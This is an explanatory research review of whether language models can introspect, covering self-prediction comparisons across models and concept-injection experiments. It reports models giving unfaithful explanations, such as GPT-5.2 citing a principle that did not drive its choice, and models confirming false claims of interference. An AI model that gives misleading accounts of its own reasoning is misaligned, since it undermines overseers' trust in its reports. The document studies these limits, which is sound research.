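A model may describe itself accurately only because it is good at judging how language models behave. To test for this, experimenters can use a second model as an outside observer. They give both models the same evidence about the first model and ask both the same questions about it. If the first model does better, something other than the shared evidence must have helped. Researchers usually conclude that the first model has privileged access to its own states.

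This cross-model comparison controls for something different from a prompted description. A prompted description keeps the model's knowledge of the concept fixed and takes away the internal state. The cross-model comparison keeps the evidence about the target fixed and changes the model, so the two explainers may know very different amounts about volcanoes. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 for describing its own concept vectors, and a much larger model scores 0.62 on the same vectors. The larger model seems slightly better at reading them. But if prompted descriptions score 0.80 for the small model and 0.95 for the large one, with a guess rate of 0.05, the identification rates are 0.73 and 0.63. The small model recognises more of its own concepts, and the large one makes up for this by writing better descriptions. (All these numbers are invented.)

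Experimenters can also deal with differences in ability by running the comparison in both directions. As a simplification, suppose that explainer E's score on target T is

S(E, T) = skill of E + ease of T + b (only if E and T are the same model).

Then for two models A and B,

b = [S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A)] / 2.

Skill and ease cancel out, which leaves the own-model advantage b. This includes anything that makes a model better suited to explaining itself than that particular other model is, such as having learned from the same training data, so it need not be privileged access.

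### Predicting the second letter of an answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a version of this comparison on whether models know which questions they can answer, with mixed but generally positive results. Later work builds on the version in *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They ask a model to suppose it had been given a certain prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and to name the second character of its response. They check the answer against what the model does when it receives that prompt in a separate conversation, so if it continues with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Other questions ask whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to reply without writing out any reasoning.

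Binder and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on six datasets that neither had trained on, though the kinds of question were the same as in training.

| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 70B's behaviour | Accuracy on GPT-4o's behaviour |
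|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The formula gives an own-model advantage of about 15 percentage points. GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, so capability doesn't explain why Llama predicted itself better than GPT-4o did. More examples wouldn't have helped GPT-4o much, because its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. However, GPT-3.5 had an own-model advantage of only 0.8 points.

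One further result is harder to explain by what the models learned from the examples. The examples contained only each model's most likely answer, but the models also learned roughly how likely their other answers were. For instance, a model that says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10% when asked for an animal should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On one test of this kind, training Llama on its own behaviour reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-model training only reduced it to 21.3. Llama's improvement was smaller on other questions.

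In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and this data included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. Its self-predictions had therefore partly adjusted to its new behaviour.

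### Simulating an answer before describing it

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. The model first works out internally how it would continue the prompt ("Fuji"), and later layers pick out the requested property (the second letter, "u"). The researchers didn't test this mechanism directly, but it would explain their results well. A model whose weights have changed would automatically simulate its new answer, and it would also have access to the probabilities of its possible answers. Another model would simulate its own answer, perhaps "Everest", and predict "v".

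Models did no better than always giving the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. These failures are also consistent with self-simulation, because a model can probably work out its next word before answering, but not a whole story.

When Binder, Chua and colleagues summarised *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* on a forum, commenters objected that the behaviour it describes isn't introspection. They suggested that fine-tuning may just teach the model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and answer the question inside. One commenter compared this to asking who the 42nd US president's mother was, which a model can answer without first writing "Bill Clinton". On this view, a model predicts itself well because it gives the same answer when the question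 is rephrased.

Binder and colleagues replied that the result isn't trivial, since models predict themselves badly without training. Before training, GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama 70B was at predicting GPT-3.5. They also argued that people can learn about their own values by imagining what they would do in a dilemma, so simulation is a legitimate source of self-knowledge.

Both sides seem to assume much the same mechanism and to disagree mainly about what to call it. Self-simulation gives the model an advantage over outsiders, so it counts as privileged access if that is all the term requires. But the model can simulate itself by starting the task and reporting on the result, without representing any fact about itself. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability has no practical use on these tasks, because anyone with the model can give it the original prompt and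 look at the answer.

An experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues gives a similar result on a more useful question. The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to say whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. Untrained models are very bad at this. Qwen3-8B got only 8.9% exactly right about itself. After training, it got 83.4% right, compared with 58.1% for Llama-3.1-8B explaining Qwen. When Llama was the target, Llama got 63.8% right and Qwen got 56.7%. The own-model advantage averages about 16 points, close to the figure for second letters. Self-simulation is again the natural explanation, because a model can find out what it would say without the hint by answering the question again without it.

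### When the other model is almost the same

If self-simulation explains the advantage, any model that would have given the same answers as the target could simulate it just as well. The size of the advantage therefore depends on how much the comparison model differs from the target, and GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, make this criticism of Binder and colleagues and control for similarity in their own experiments. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no extra training. Some were versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting weights. In the grammar experiment, each item is a pair of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and one not. They measure a model's direct preference from the probabilities it gives the sentences,

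D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

They then ask the model a question about the sentences, such as which is better English, and calculate a second preference, M, from the probabilities of its possible replies. If model A can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its M should follow its own D more closely than it follows the D of a similar model B.

The correlation between M and D never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. One model's M agreed better with another model's D when the two models had more similar D values, but there was no extra agreement when M and D came from the same model. Song and colleagues got the same result for predicting the next word, including on random sequences of words, where there is no correct answer that could make the models agree.

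The control has a blind spot, though. Suppose that A's answers come from its own probabilities plus unrelated noise. Then

corr(M_A, D_B) = corr(M_A, D_A) × corr(D_A, D_B).

If model A's answers correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, and those correlate at 0.98 with model B's, then A's answers correlate at 0.196 with B's probabilities. A is reporting its own state, but its answers agree with its own probabilities no more than the similarity between the two models predicts. A lack of extra agreement is therefore weak evidence against introspection.

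But once Song and colleagues controlled for similarity, they found that a model's answers agreed slightly less with its own probabilities than one would expect from their agreement with other models' probabilities. We would expect this if the answers draw on knowledge of English that all the models share, but not if the models were introspecting noisily. The result is consistent with that of Binder and colleagues, whose models also predicted themselves badly before training.

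A more sensitive test would use only the cases where two very similar models behave differently. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, come close to this by comparing a model with its own earlier version. They collected Qwen3-8B's answers with and without a hint, and trained it to explain how removing the hint would change its answer. The training minimises

explanation loss + λ × (change in the model's answers),

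where λ sets how strongly training discourages the model from changing its behaviour. Its answers change somewhat anyway. The labels describe the original model, so a model that merely learned them should explain its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour.

Instead, the trained model explained its current behaviour better. When the two versions called for different explanations, it chose the one that fitted its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for judging people in Reddit stories and 63% for predicting whether the model would refuse a request. The effect reversed when λ was set to zero.

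Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen entirely on explanations of Llama's behaviour, which agreed with explanations of Qwen's on only 53% of examples. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted its own current behaviour better than they fitted Llama's or the original Qwen's. It seems that the training labels mainly taught Qwen how to answer such questions, and that Qwen supplied the content by simulating itself.

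Guo and colleagues think the effect occurs only if the labels agree often enough with the model's current behaviour. When they replaced some labels with random wrong ones, the effect appeared at 70% agreement but not at 60%. This is hard to reconcile with the Llama result, where agreement was probably lower. Random wrong labels may do more harm than labels that consistently describe another model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their learning-rate experiments also suggest that agreement is not the whole explanation.

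They also found evidence that the model's answers and explanations share a mechanism. They copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained with λ at zero. Some correlation is expected because both prompts contain the same question, but the increase is good evidence for something like self-simulation.

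This experiment tests one explainer on two targets, whereas a cross-model comparison would test two explainers on one target. Guo and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the model's current behaviour was simply easier for any outside model to learn, but another model trained on examples of that behaviour might still explain it equally well. One of their other experiments has a similar limitation. They taught Qwen to answer nonsense questions that no model could have known about, and it was 90.5% accurate at explaining how hints affected these answers, without training on any such explanations. A version that hadn't learned the answers performed at chance, but it also lacked the relevant evidence.

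### Reading vectors in a familiar format

Self-simulation can't easily explain success at describing concept vectors, since there is no prompt for the model to answer. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B and scored the descriptions out of 100. For new features, the score measures agreement with the official labels. For ordinary activations, it measures how well a description predicts where in a text the activation's direction is strongest.

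| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | New features | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pre-trained projection | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a random initial projection | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
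| Llama-3.1-8B without training | – | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target clearly beats Qwen and the much larger Llama, but this doesn't establish that it has privileged access to its own states. As Singh and colleagues point out, an outside model first has to learn to translate vectors from the target's format, so the comparison may be measuring how hard that translation is.

The table supports this objection. The target has no real lead over Llama-3-8B, a separate model with very similar activations. On ordinary activations, Qwen does worse after training than Llama does without any, so its main difficulty is probably the format. The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter Llama are the most direct evidence. Its vectors have more dimensions than the target's, so it needs a projection matrix. Li, Guo and colleagues either initialized this matrix randomly or pre-trained it to match the two models' activations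 on ordinary web text, without any explanations. The pre-trained matrix closed 83% of the gap to the target on new features and 57% on ordinary activations.

A model isn't always its own best explainer. Among models trained to describe features of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Being able to follow instructions seems to have mattered more here than having exactly the same activations.

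One reply is to accept the objection but count a shared format as a form of privileged access. Li, Guo and colleagues more or less do this, since they measure privileged access by the similarity of activations. A shared format also has practical benefits. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final score, depending on the test, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. This is a good reason to use a copy of the target as the explainer. But if an outside model can gain the same advantage from a better matrix, the information was never exclusive to the target.

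A stronger reply is that models also explain themselves better when there is no vector to read. In the experiments on hints and second letters, both models see only text, so a shared format can't explain why the target does better. Another experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues helps separate the two sources of advantage. The target reads "Paris is the capital of" while the experimenters replace some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer sees the text and the inserted activation, and must predict how the output will change.

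Qwen predicted 64.0% of its own outcomes exactly, while Llama predicted 54.1% of them. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the activation, it still predicted 59.9%, so more than half of its lead over Llama remained. With Llama as the target, about half of Llama's lead over Qwen remained. The part that remained probably comes from the model's ability to predict how it would respond to the text, and a shared format may explain the rest.

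The objection is therefore fairly convincing for feature descriptions but can't explain the own-model advantage in general. A fairer test of feature descriptions would first train an outside model on the target's activations until it could recover other information from them, such as the surrounding text, as accurately as the target. If the target still described features better, format would be a much less likely explanation.

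### Explaining a decision to an outside reader

Most explanations that users see are ordinary written reasons, which may or may not say anything about internal states. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether these reasons help someone predict the model's other decisions. For example:

1. A model reads a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains the decision.
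2. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the decision, and predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient.
3. The predictor makes the same prediction with the explanation available.

If a_without and a_with are the predictor's accuracies, the score is

(a_with − a_without) / (1 − a_without).

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it provides a third of the possible improvement and scores 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

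Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had made the same decision. They also used predictors from outside both families.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
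| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was more useful than another model's in all five families, even when the other model was stronger, and each difference was statistically significant. But another model's explanation provided 88 to 95% of the benefit, so most of the predictive value comes from reasons that any capable model would give for the same decision. A cardiologist's explanation of why a particular patient might have heart disease could help just as much without describing the model.

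Even the remaining 2 to 4 points may not come from introspection. Most of the models write out reasoning before they answer, so they can base their explanation on text that the other model never saw. Mayne and colleagues note that Gemma 3 has an advantage without such reasoning. But they varied whether models gave the explanation before or after the answer, and an explanation that comes first can influence the decision. The other model also has much less evidence about the target than in Binder and colleagues' experiments. It made the same decision as the target, but it explains its own decision and has not been trained on how the target decides. An outsider who had seen a few hundred of the target's decisions might well close a gap of this size.

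The average score also hides some bad explanations. Mayne and colleagues classed between 5% and 15% as highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though plausible, evidently wasn't the reason for its choice.

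In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outside observer does better with access to the target's activations. They used unexpected behaviour found in responses to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and predicts whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

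Karvonen and colleagues gave the observer an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a list of active sparse autoencoder features. None of these improved its predictions about Gemma or Qwen3-8B, and the result was the same with observers from two other model families. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly linked the two as cause and effect.

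The tools may be failing to extract the relevant information, but they are also poorly matched to the question. An activation arises while the target model processes one prompt, and the observer has to predict what the model would do with a different one. The model's weights determine that behavior, and even a perfectly faithful description of a single activation may not reveal it.

### Why the results differ

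The following table puts the comparisons side by side. Where both directions are available, the advantage comes from the formula for b.

| Task | Training for the task | Comparison model | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a property of a short answer | Both models | Different family | About 15 points |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint | Both models | Different family | About 16 points |
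| Predicting the effect of replacing an activation | Both models | Different family | About 8 points |
| Predicting whether "Are you sure?" changes an answer | Both models | Different family | −2 points |
| Describing features of Llama-3.1-8B | Both models | Llama-3-8B | About 0 |
| Describing features of Llama-3.1-8B | Both models | Qwen3-8B | About 6 points |
| Judging grammar | None | Near-identical to unrelated | None beyond similarity |
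| Giving reasons for a decision | None | Different families | 2 to 4 points |

The strength of the outside model explains little of this. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama both explained weaker models less well than those models explained themselves. The target's ability may matter more. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in explaining itself, and Binder and colleagues suspect it was too weak to work out its answer and then a property of that answer without writing anything down.

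Models are poor at predicting their own behaviour without training on the task, and every large advantage in the table comes after training on thousands of examples. The results are therefore less informative about the models people ordinarily use. A deployed model might be able to simulate itself but not do so when a user asks why it gave an answer.

The task also makes a difference. In the "Are you sure?" test by Binder and colleagues, Llama predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Both were well above the 50% baseline, so the behaviour was predictable, but an outsider could learn to predict it equally well. Perhaps Llama changes its answer on the kinds of question that most models find difficult. By contrast, the second letter of Llama's next word depends on many arbitrary details of its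 training, so an outsider has no general rule to learn. Self-simulation should help most when the behaviour is particular to the model and short enough to work out in advance.

This suggests caution about training models to explain more complicated behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The training helped on new kinds of prompt and on a test with hints, which was unlike the training data. They don't attribute this to introspection or privileged access, because a model could improve by learning how language models in general react to edits, and because the behaviour often depends on a long response that the model can't simulate before answering. Comparing the trained model with its untrained version can't show whether the improvement came from privileged access or from general knowledge of language models.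 The right comparison is with a second model trained on the same examples, preferably one very similar to the target, and the most informative cases are those where the two models would behave differently.

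## Can a model notice and name a concept placed in its activations?

In concept injection, the experimenter puts a state into the model that neither the text nor the model's training would predict, then asks the model about it. This differs from testing whether a model can predict its own answers, which it may do well simply by doing the task early and reporting the result. After an injection, the model may report that something is unusual, report that someone altered its activations, or name the concept. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, and many published rates combine them.

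### How an injection trial works

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested Claude models with the following procedure:

1. The experimenter builds a vector for a word from the prompt "Tell me about {word}.", as for v_volcano.
2. A prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
3. On injection trials, the experimenter adds the vector to the activations at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the reply. On control trials, the experimenter adds nothing.
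4. A second model grades the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injection, names the right concept, and reports the injection before using the concept's word.

The text is the same on trials with and without the injected vector, so any systematic difference in the replies must come from the vector. Ordinary questions don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows what the model would have said in a different state.

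The vector can still cause a true report by a route that avoids the state the report describes. Macar and colleagues discuss this worry, known as causal bypassing, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Naming the injected concept is vulnerable to this, as in the earlier example of the "bread" direction. Reporting that an injection occurred is less vulnerable, so most of the work on mechanisms focuses on detection.

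### One success in five

At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials. In 100 control trials, it never reported an injection. This is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

How the model fails depends on the strength of the vector. If the vector is weak, the model usually just denies detecting an injected thought. Sometimes the concept affects the reply anyway, as when an "ocean" vector produced "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." If the vector is too strong, the model talks about the concept instead of answering the question. For example, a "vegetables" vector made it say that "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

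Lindsey tested whether the model claims an injection only because the vector pushes it to talk about the concept and the claim gives it a chance to do so. The prompt invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, but it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Macar and colleagues ran a stricter test on two open models, penalising any mention of a concept. The models still reported injections at moderate rates, with no false positives.

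The results depend heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", an injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies looked like recognition of the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the Claude models. Among the others, more capable models weren't reliably better, and some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injections on control trials.

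### Is the vector just noise?

A model could have a high detection rate without detecting anything. When asked whether it notices an injected concept, it usually answers "no". Injecting a large vector disturbs the computation, which could make that answer less certain and "yes" more likely. Control trials can't rule this out because they contain no disturbance, so a false positive rate of zero is weaker evidence of detection than it seems.

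Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and found no increase in affirmative answers. This doesn't hold for every model. Macar and colleagues cite experiments by Godet on Mistral-22B, where injections shifted the answer to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as they shifted the answer to the question about injections. Godet later found above-chance detection on a task that didn't require a yes-or-no answer, so a bias toward "yes" may not fully explain even the Mistral results.

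In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald used control questions that were much closer to the real question. They injected vectors into Qwen3-235B and asked whether another model had received an injection, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the model reported injections into another model as often as into itself. Even at layer 30, one of the better layers, with an injection strength of 6, it answered yes to the question about hands on 29% of trials and to the one about the cow on 16.3% of coherent trials.

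Neither rate was as high as the rate for the real question at the better layers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some detection remains. This seems right, but it is less than the headline rates suggest. A fair detection rate would subtract the "yes" rate on the closest control question under the same injection, rather than the rate without an injection, which is nearly always zero.

As another check, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, replaced their concept vectors with random noise of the same length, and the probability of "yes" barely changed. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 reported random vectors on 9 of 100 trials, but only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting. The simplest version of the noise explanation therefore fails. But vectors of equal length may not disturb a model equally, because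 later layers may reduce the effect of a random direction more than that of a meaningful one. Matching vectors by how much they change the answers to unrelated questions would be a better control.

### How Gemma gets from a vector to "yes"

Macar and colleagues injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B's activations and traced how the model detects them. With their standard settings, the model reported about 39% of injections and gave no false positives.

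They first tested whether some concept vectors simply point in a direction that means "yes". They defined the mean-difference direction as the average vector for well-detected concepts minus the average for poorly detected ones. If this direction fully explained detection, replacing a well-detected concept's component along it with that of a poorly detected concept should have eliminated detection. The swap lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything except that component lowered it to 44.4%, so both parts matter.

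In another test, they take two well-detected concepts, A and B, and inject first v_A − v_B and then v_B − v_A. If detection came only from a push towards "yes" along a fixed direction, reversing the vector would reverse the push, so at most one of the two should trigger detection, but both did in 23.3% of pairs.

To find the mechanism, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that approximate the work of an MLP with a large set of features. Two kinds of feature stood out:

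- Gate features support the answer "no". They are most active without an injection and become less active as the vector gets stronger, whether it points forwards or backwards.
- Evidence carriers become more active as the vector gets stronger. Some relate to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of topic in informal text.

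The injected vector activates evidence carriers in the layers just after the injection. These carriers suppress the gates in later layers that otherwise make the model answer "no" by default.

The evidence for the gates is good. Resetting the 200 strongest gates to their values from a run without an injection reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injection trials into ordinary runs made the model falsely report an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Removing the 200 features that most directly promote "yes" made no meaningful difference. The role of the evidence carriers is harder to establish because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Removing them roughly doubled the main gate's activity for six example concepts, but removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

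This process is more complicated than a threshold on the length of the activation, an explanation that Macar and colleagues tested and ruled out. But it somewhat resembles the noise explanation, since the vector works mainly by removing the support for "no". Many of the gates respond to text where someone is about to answer a question negatively, so they may not be specific to injections. One could check by injecting a vector while asking whether 1+1=3. If the same gates shut down, something else must keep the answer at "no".

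### Where the ability comes from

Gemma's base model, which has had no training as an assistant, reported injections on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials at low and moderate strengths, about the same as the instruction-tuned model at its best setting. The base model also reported them on 42.3% of control trials. It was giving plausible answers at about the same rate whether or not a concept had been injected, so the injection trials alone would have wrongly suggested that it could detect injections.

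OLMo-3.1-32B is an open model with a public checkpoint after each stage of training, so Macar and colleagues could see when it began to detect injected vectors. Training on example answers didn't help; after that stage, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate was −11.5 percentage points. The difference rose to 9.8 points after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO with shuffled preferences, it was only 0.6 points, so the model still couldn't tell injection trials from control trials. None of the training domains was necessary, so the model probably didn't learn to detect injections from examples about its own mind. A simpler possibility is that preference training teaches the model to say "no" by default, and that the model can detect a vector only when it disrupts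 a reliable default.

Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability. The researchers removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, and at a strength of 2 its detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3%. The share of injections it both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Dividing the second rate by the first,

P(names it | detects it) = P(detects and names it) / P(detects it),

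gives 43% before the change and 38% after. Removing refusals made the model much more willing to report an injection but no better at saying what it was.

### Noticing an injection that has ended

In the experiments so far, the vector was usually still present while the model answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues instead added a vector to layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about an injection. The model could still use the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier tokens. Its first reply was fixed in advance, so it couldn't infer anything from its own wording.

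When asked plainly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding the abstract of Lindsey's study and a document explaining how information about earlier states could reach later tokens raised these probabilities to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. A cheerful text about gardening helped much less, as did meaningless filler of the same length.

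A model's sampled answers may understate what is in its activations. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes activations at intermediate layers as though each were the last layer. When a concept was injected, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in larger models on trials where the final answer was "no". But a signal that only an experimenter can decode is evidence about the model's state but not yet a self-explanation.

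The effect of the prompt is also hard to predict. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Injections also shifted some of Qwen's answers to misleading questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than the answers about injections. Answers to the factual control questions barely changed, so the vector seems to matter most when the model is already unsure. The result with the document is still larger than any of these shifts, but choosing a prompt because it works well somewhat biases the comparison in its favor.

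### An injection or a strange prompt?

A model that says "I detect an injected thought" may have noticed only that something is odd. Lindsey's design can't distinguish detecting an injection from noticing something odd, because the only odd trials are the ones with an injection. Singh and colleagues added trials that are odd for another reason. They put about twenty lines such as "You are obsessed with olives" and "Nothing matters except olives" before the usual prompt and left the activations unchanged. They call this the gaslight condition.

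At first, the model could choose only between the two original answers, injection or no injection. Gemma3-27B reported an injection on none of the control trials, 10.9% of the real injection trials, and 48.5% of the gaslight trials. It was more than four times as likely to report an injection after reading about an obsession as after receiving a vector. However, "injection" is the closer of the two answers when a prompt has just tried to force a subject on the model.

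They then told the model about both kinds of interference and gave it three answers to choose from. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's answers, in percent, for one of their two wordings.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Added the obsessive text | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

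Llama reported interference after most of the injections, but attributed it to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. The table may still show a weak signal, because when Llama reported any interference, it called it an injection 52% of the time after a real injection, 38% after the obsessive text and 34% after neither. But the rates varied a lot between concepts, and with the other wording Llama was near chance. Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing" in the three-way test.

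In the table's oddest result, Llama answered 55.0% of the time that nobody had manipulated the prompt, even though the prompt contained a page of instructions to talk about nothing but olives. Llama could have answered correctly just by reading the prompt, without introspection, so the failure is as much evidence about how well it understood the question as about its access to its own states. The three-way test is therefore good evidence for Singh and colleagues' conclusion that success with two options doesn't show that models can recognise an injection, but weak evidence that they can't.

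A result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues supports them without this complication. In one prompt, they falsely told the Qwen model that they had fine-tuned its weights, and asked whether it detected the fine-tuning. With the helpful document, it was 84% accurate at saying "yes" when there had been an injection and "no" when there hadn't, compared with 70% when the prompt described the injection correctly. The model apparently confirmed whatever kind of interference the question mentioned.

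However, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and found that Claude models could both copy out the sentence and name the concept, each well above chance. This is some evidence that the models can tell the concept apart from the text. But the prompts asked for the text and the "thought" separately, so the models didn't have to work out where the concept had come from.

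### "Apple"

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the basic experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection peaked at 53.9% of coherent replies for Qwen and 31.7% for Llama. Correct naming never exceeded 13.9% for Qwen or 12.9% for Llama.

When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. Lindsey had noticed something similar in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which most often named "apple" and "elephant" when it reported injections on control trials.

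Habits like this can inflate a naming score. Suppose a model reports half of all injections and says "apple" in three quarters of those reports, whatever the vector. It will then name "apple" on 37.5% of trials, including trials with the apple vector. If its score for that vector is 40%, almost all of it is habit. The formula for the identification rate corrects for this. A model that knows the concept can always name it, so k is 1 and

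r = (s − g) / (1 − g),

where s is the naming rate with the concept's own vector and g, the guess rate, is the naming rate with other vectors. For "apple" this gives (0.40 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.04. The numbers are invented, but the problem is real for any list that includes a model's favourite words.

Habitual guesses add little to the average over a long list of concepts. If each reply names one concept, the guess rates for all N concepts add up to at most the detection rate D, so their average is at most D/N. With Qwen's detection rate of 53.9% and 821 concepts, that is less than 0.1%. "Apple" wasn't on the list either, so habit can't explain the 13.9%. A lenient grader could raise the guess rate, and Lederman and Mahowald say theirs was sometimes too permissive. Grading the same replies against randomly reassigned concepts would show how much this raised the guess rate.

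### Does detection carry any information about content?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the model detects that something unusual has happened but has very little information about what. They say that when it names the right concept, this is because the injected vector steers it towards talking about that concept. They compare this to an influential theory of human introspection, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and make up the details afterwards.

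The unrelated wrong guesses fit this account. If detecting a concept gave the model partial information about it, a model that failed to name "volcanoes" should at least say "mountains" more often than "apple". This is a good argument about the trials where naming failed, but it doesn't show how the model named the concept in the other trials.

Three further experiments with Qwen address that. In the first, the injection stopped at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later, so continued steering was supplying the word at those layers. At layers 20 to 40, which include those where Qwen's detection was strongest and most trustworthy, stopping the injection made no significant difference to naming. The information needed for the name must therefore have been in the stored states by the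 time the model began to reply. Lederman and Mahowald would say that it can persist there and affect the reply without the model recognising it. That is possible, but this experiment can't establish it.

The second experiment measured how many words the model wrote before naming a concept. Wrong guesses, such as "apple", came after about 12 words. Correct names came after about 15 words when the concept was injected at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was injected at layer 35. In 43 words, a steered model may have written enough hints for any reader to guess the concept, so some of the correct names may fail Lindsey's requirement of internality.

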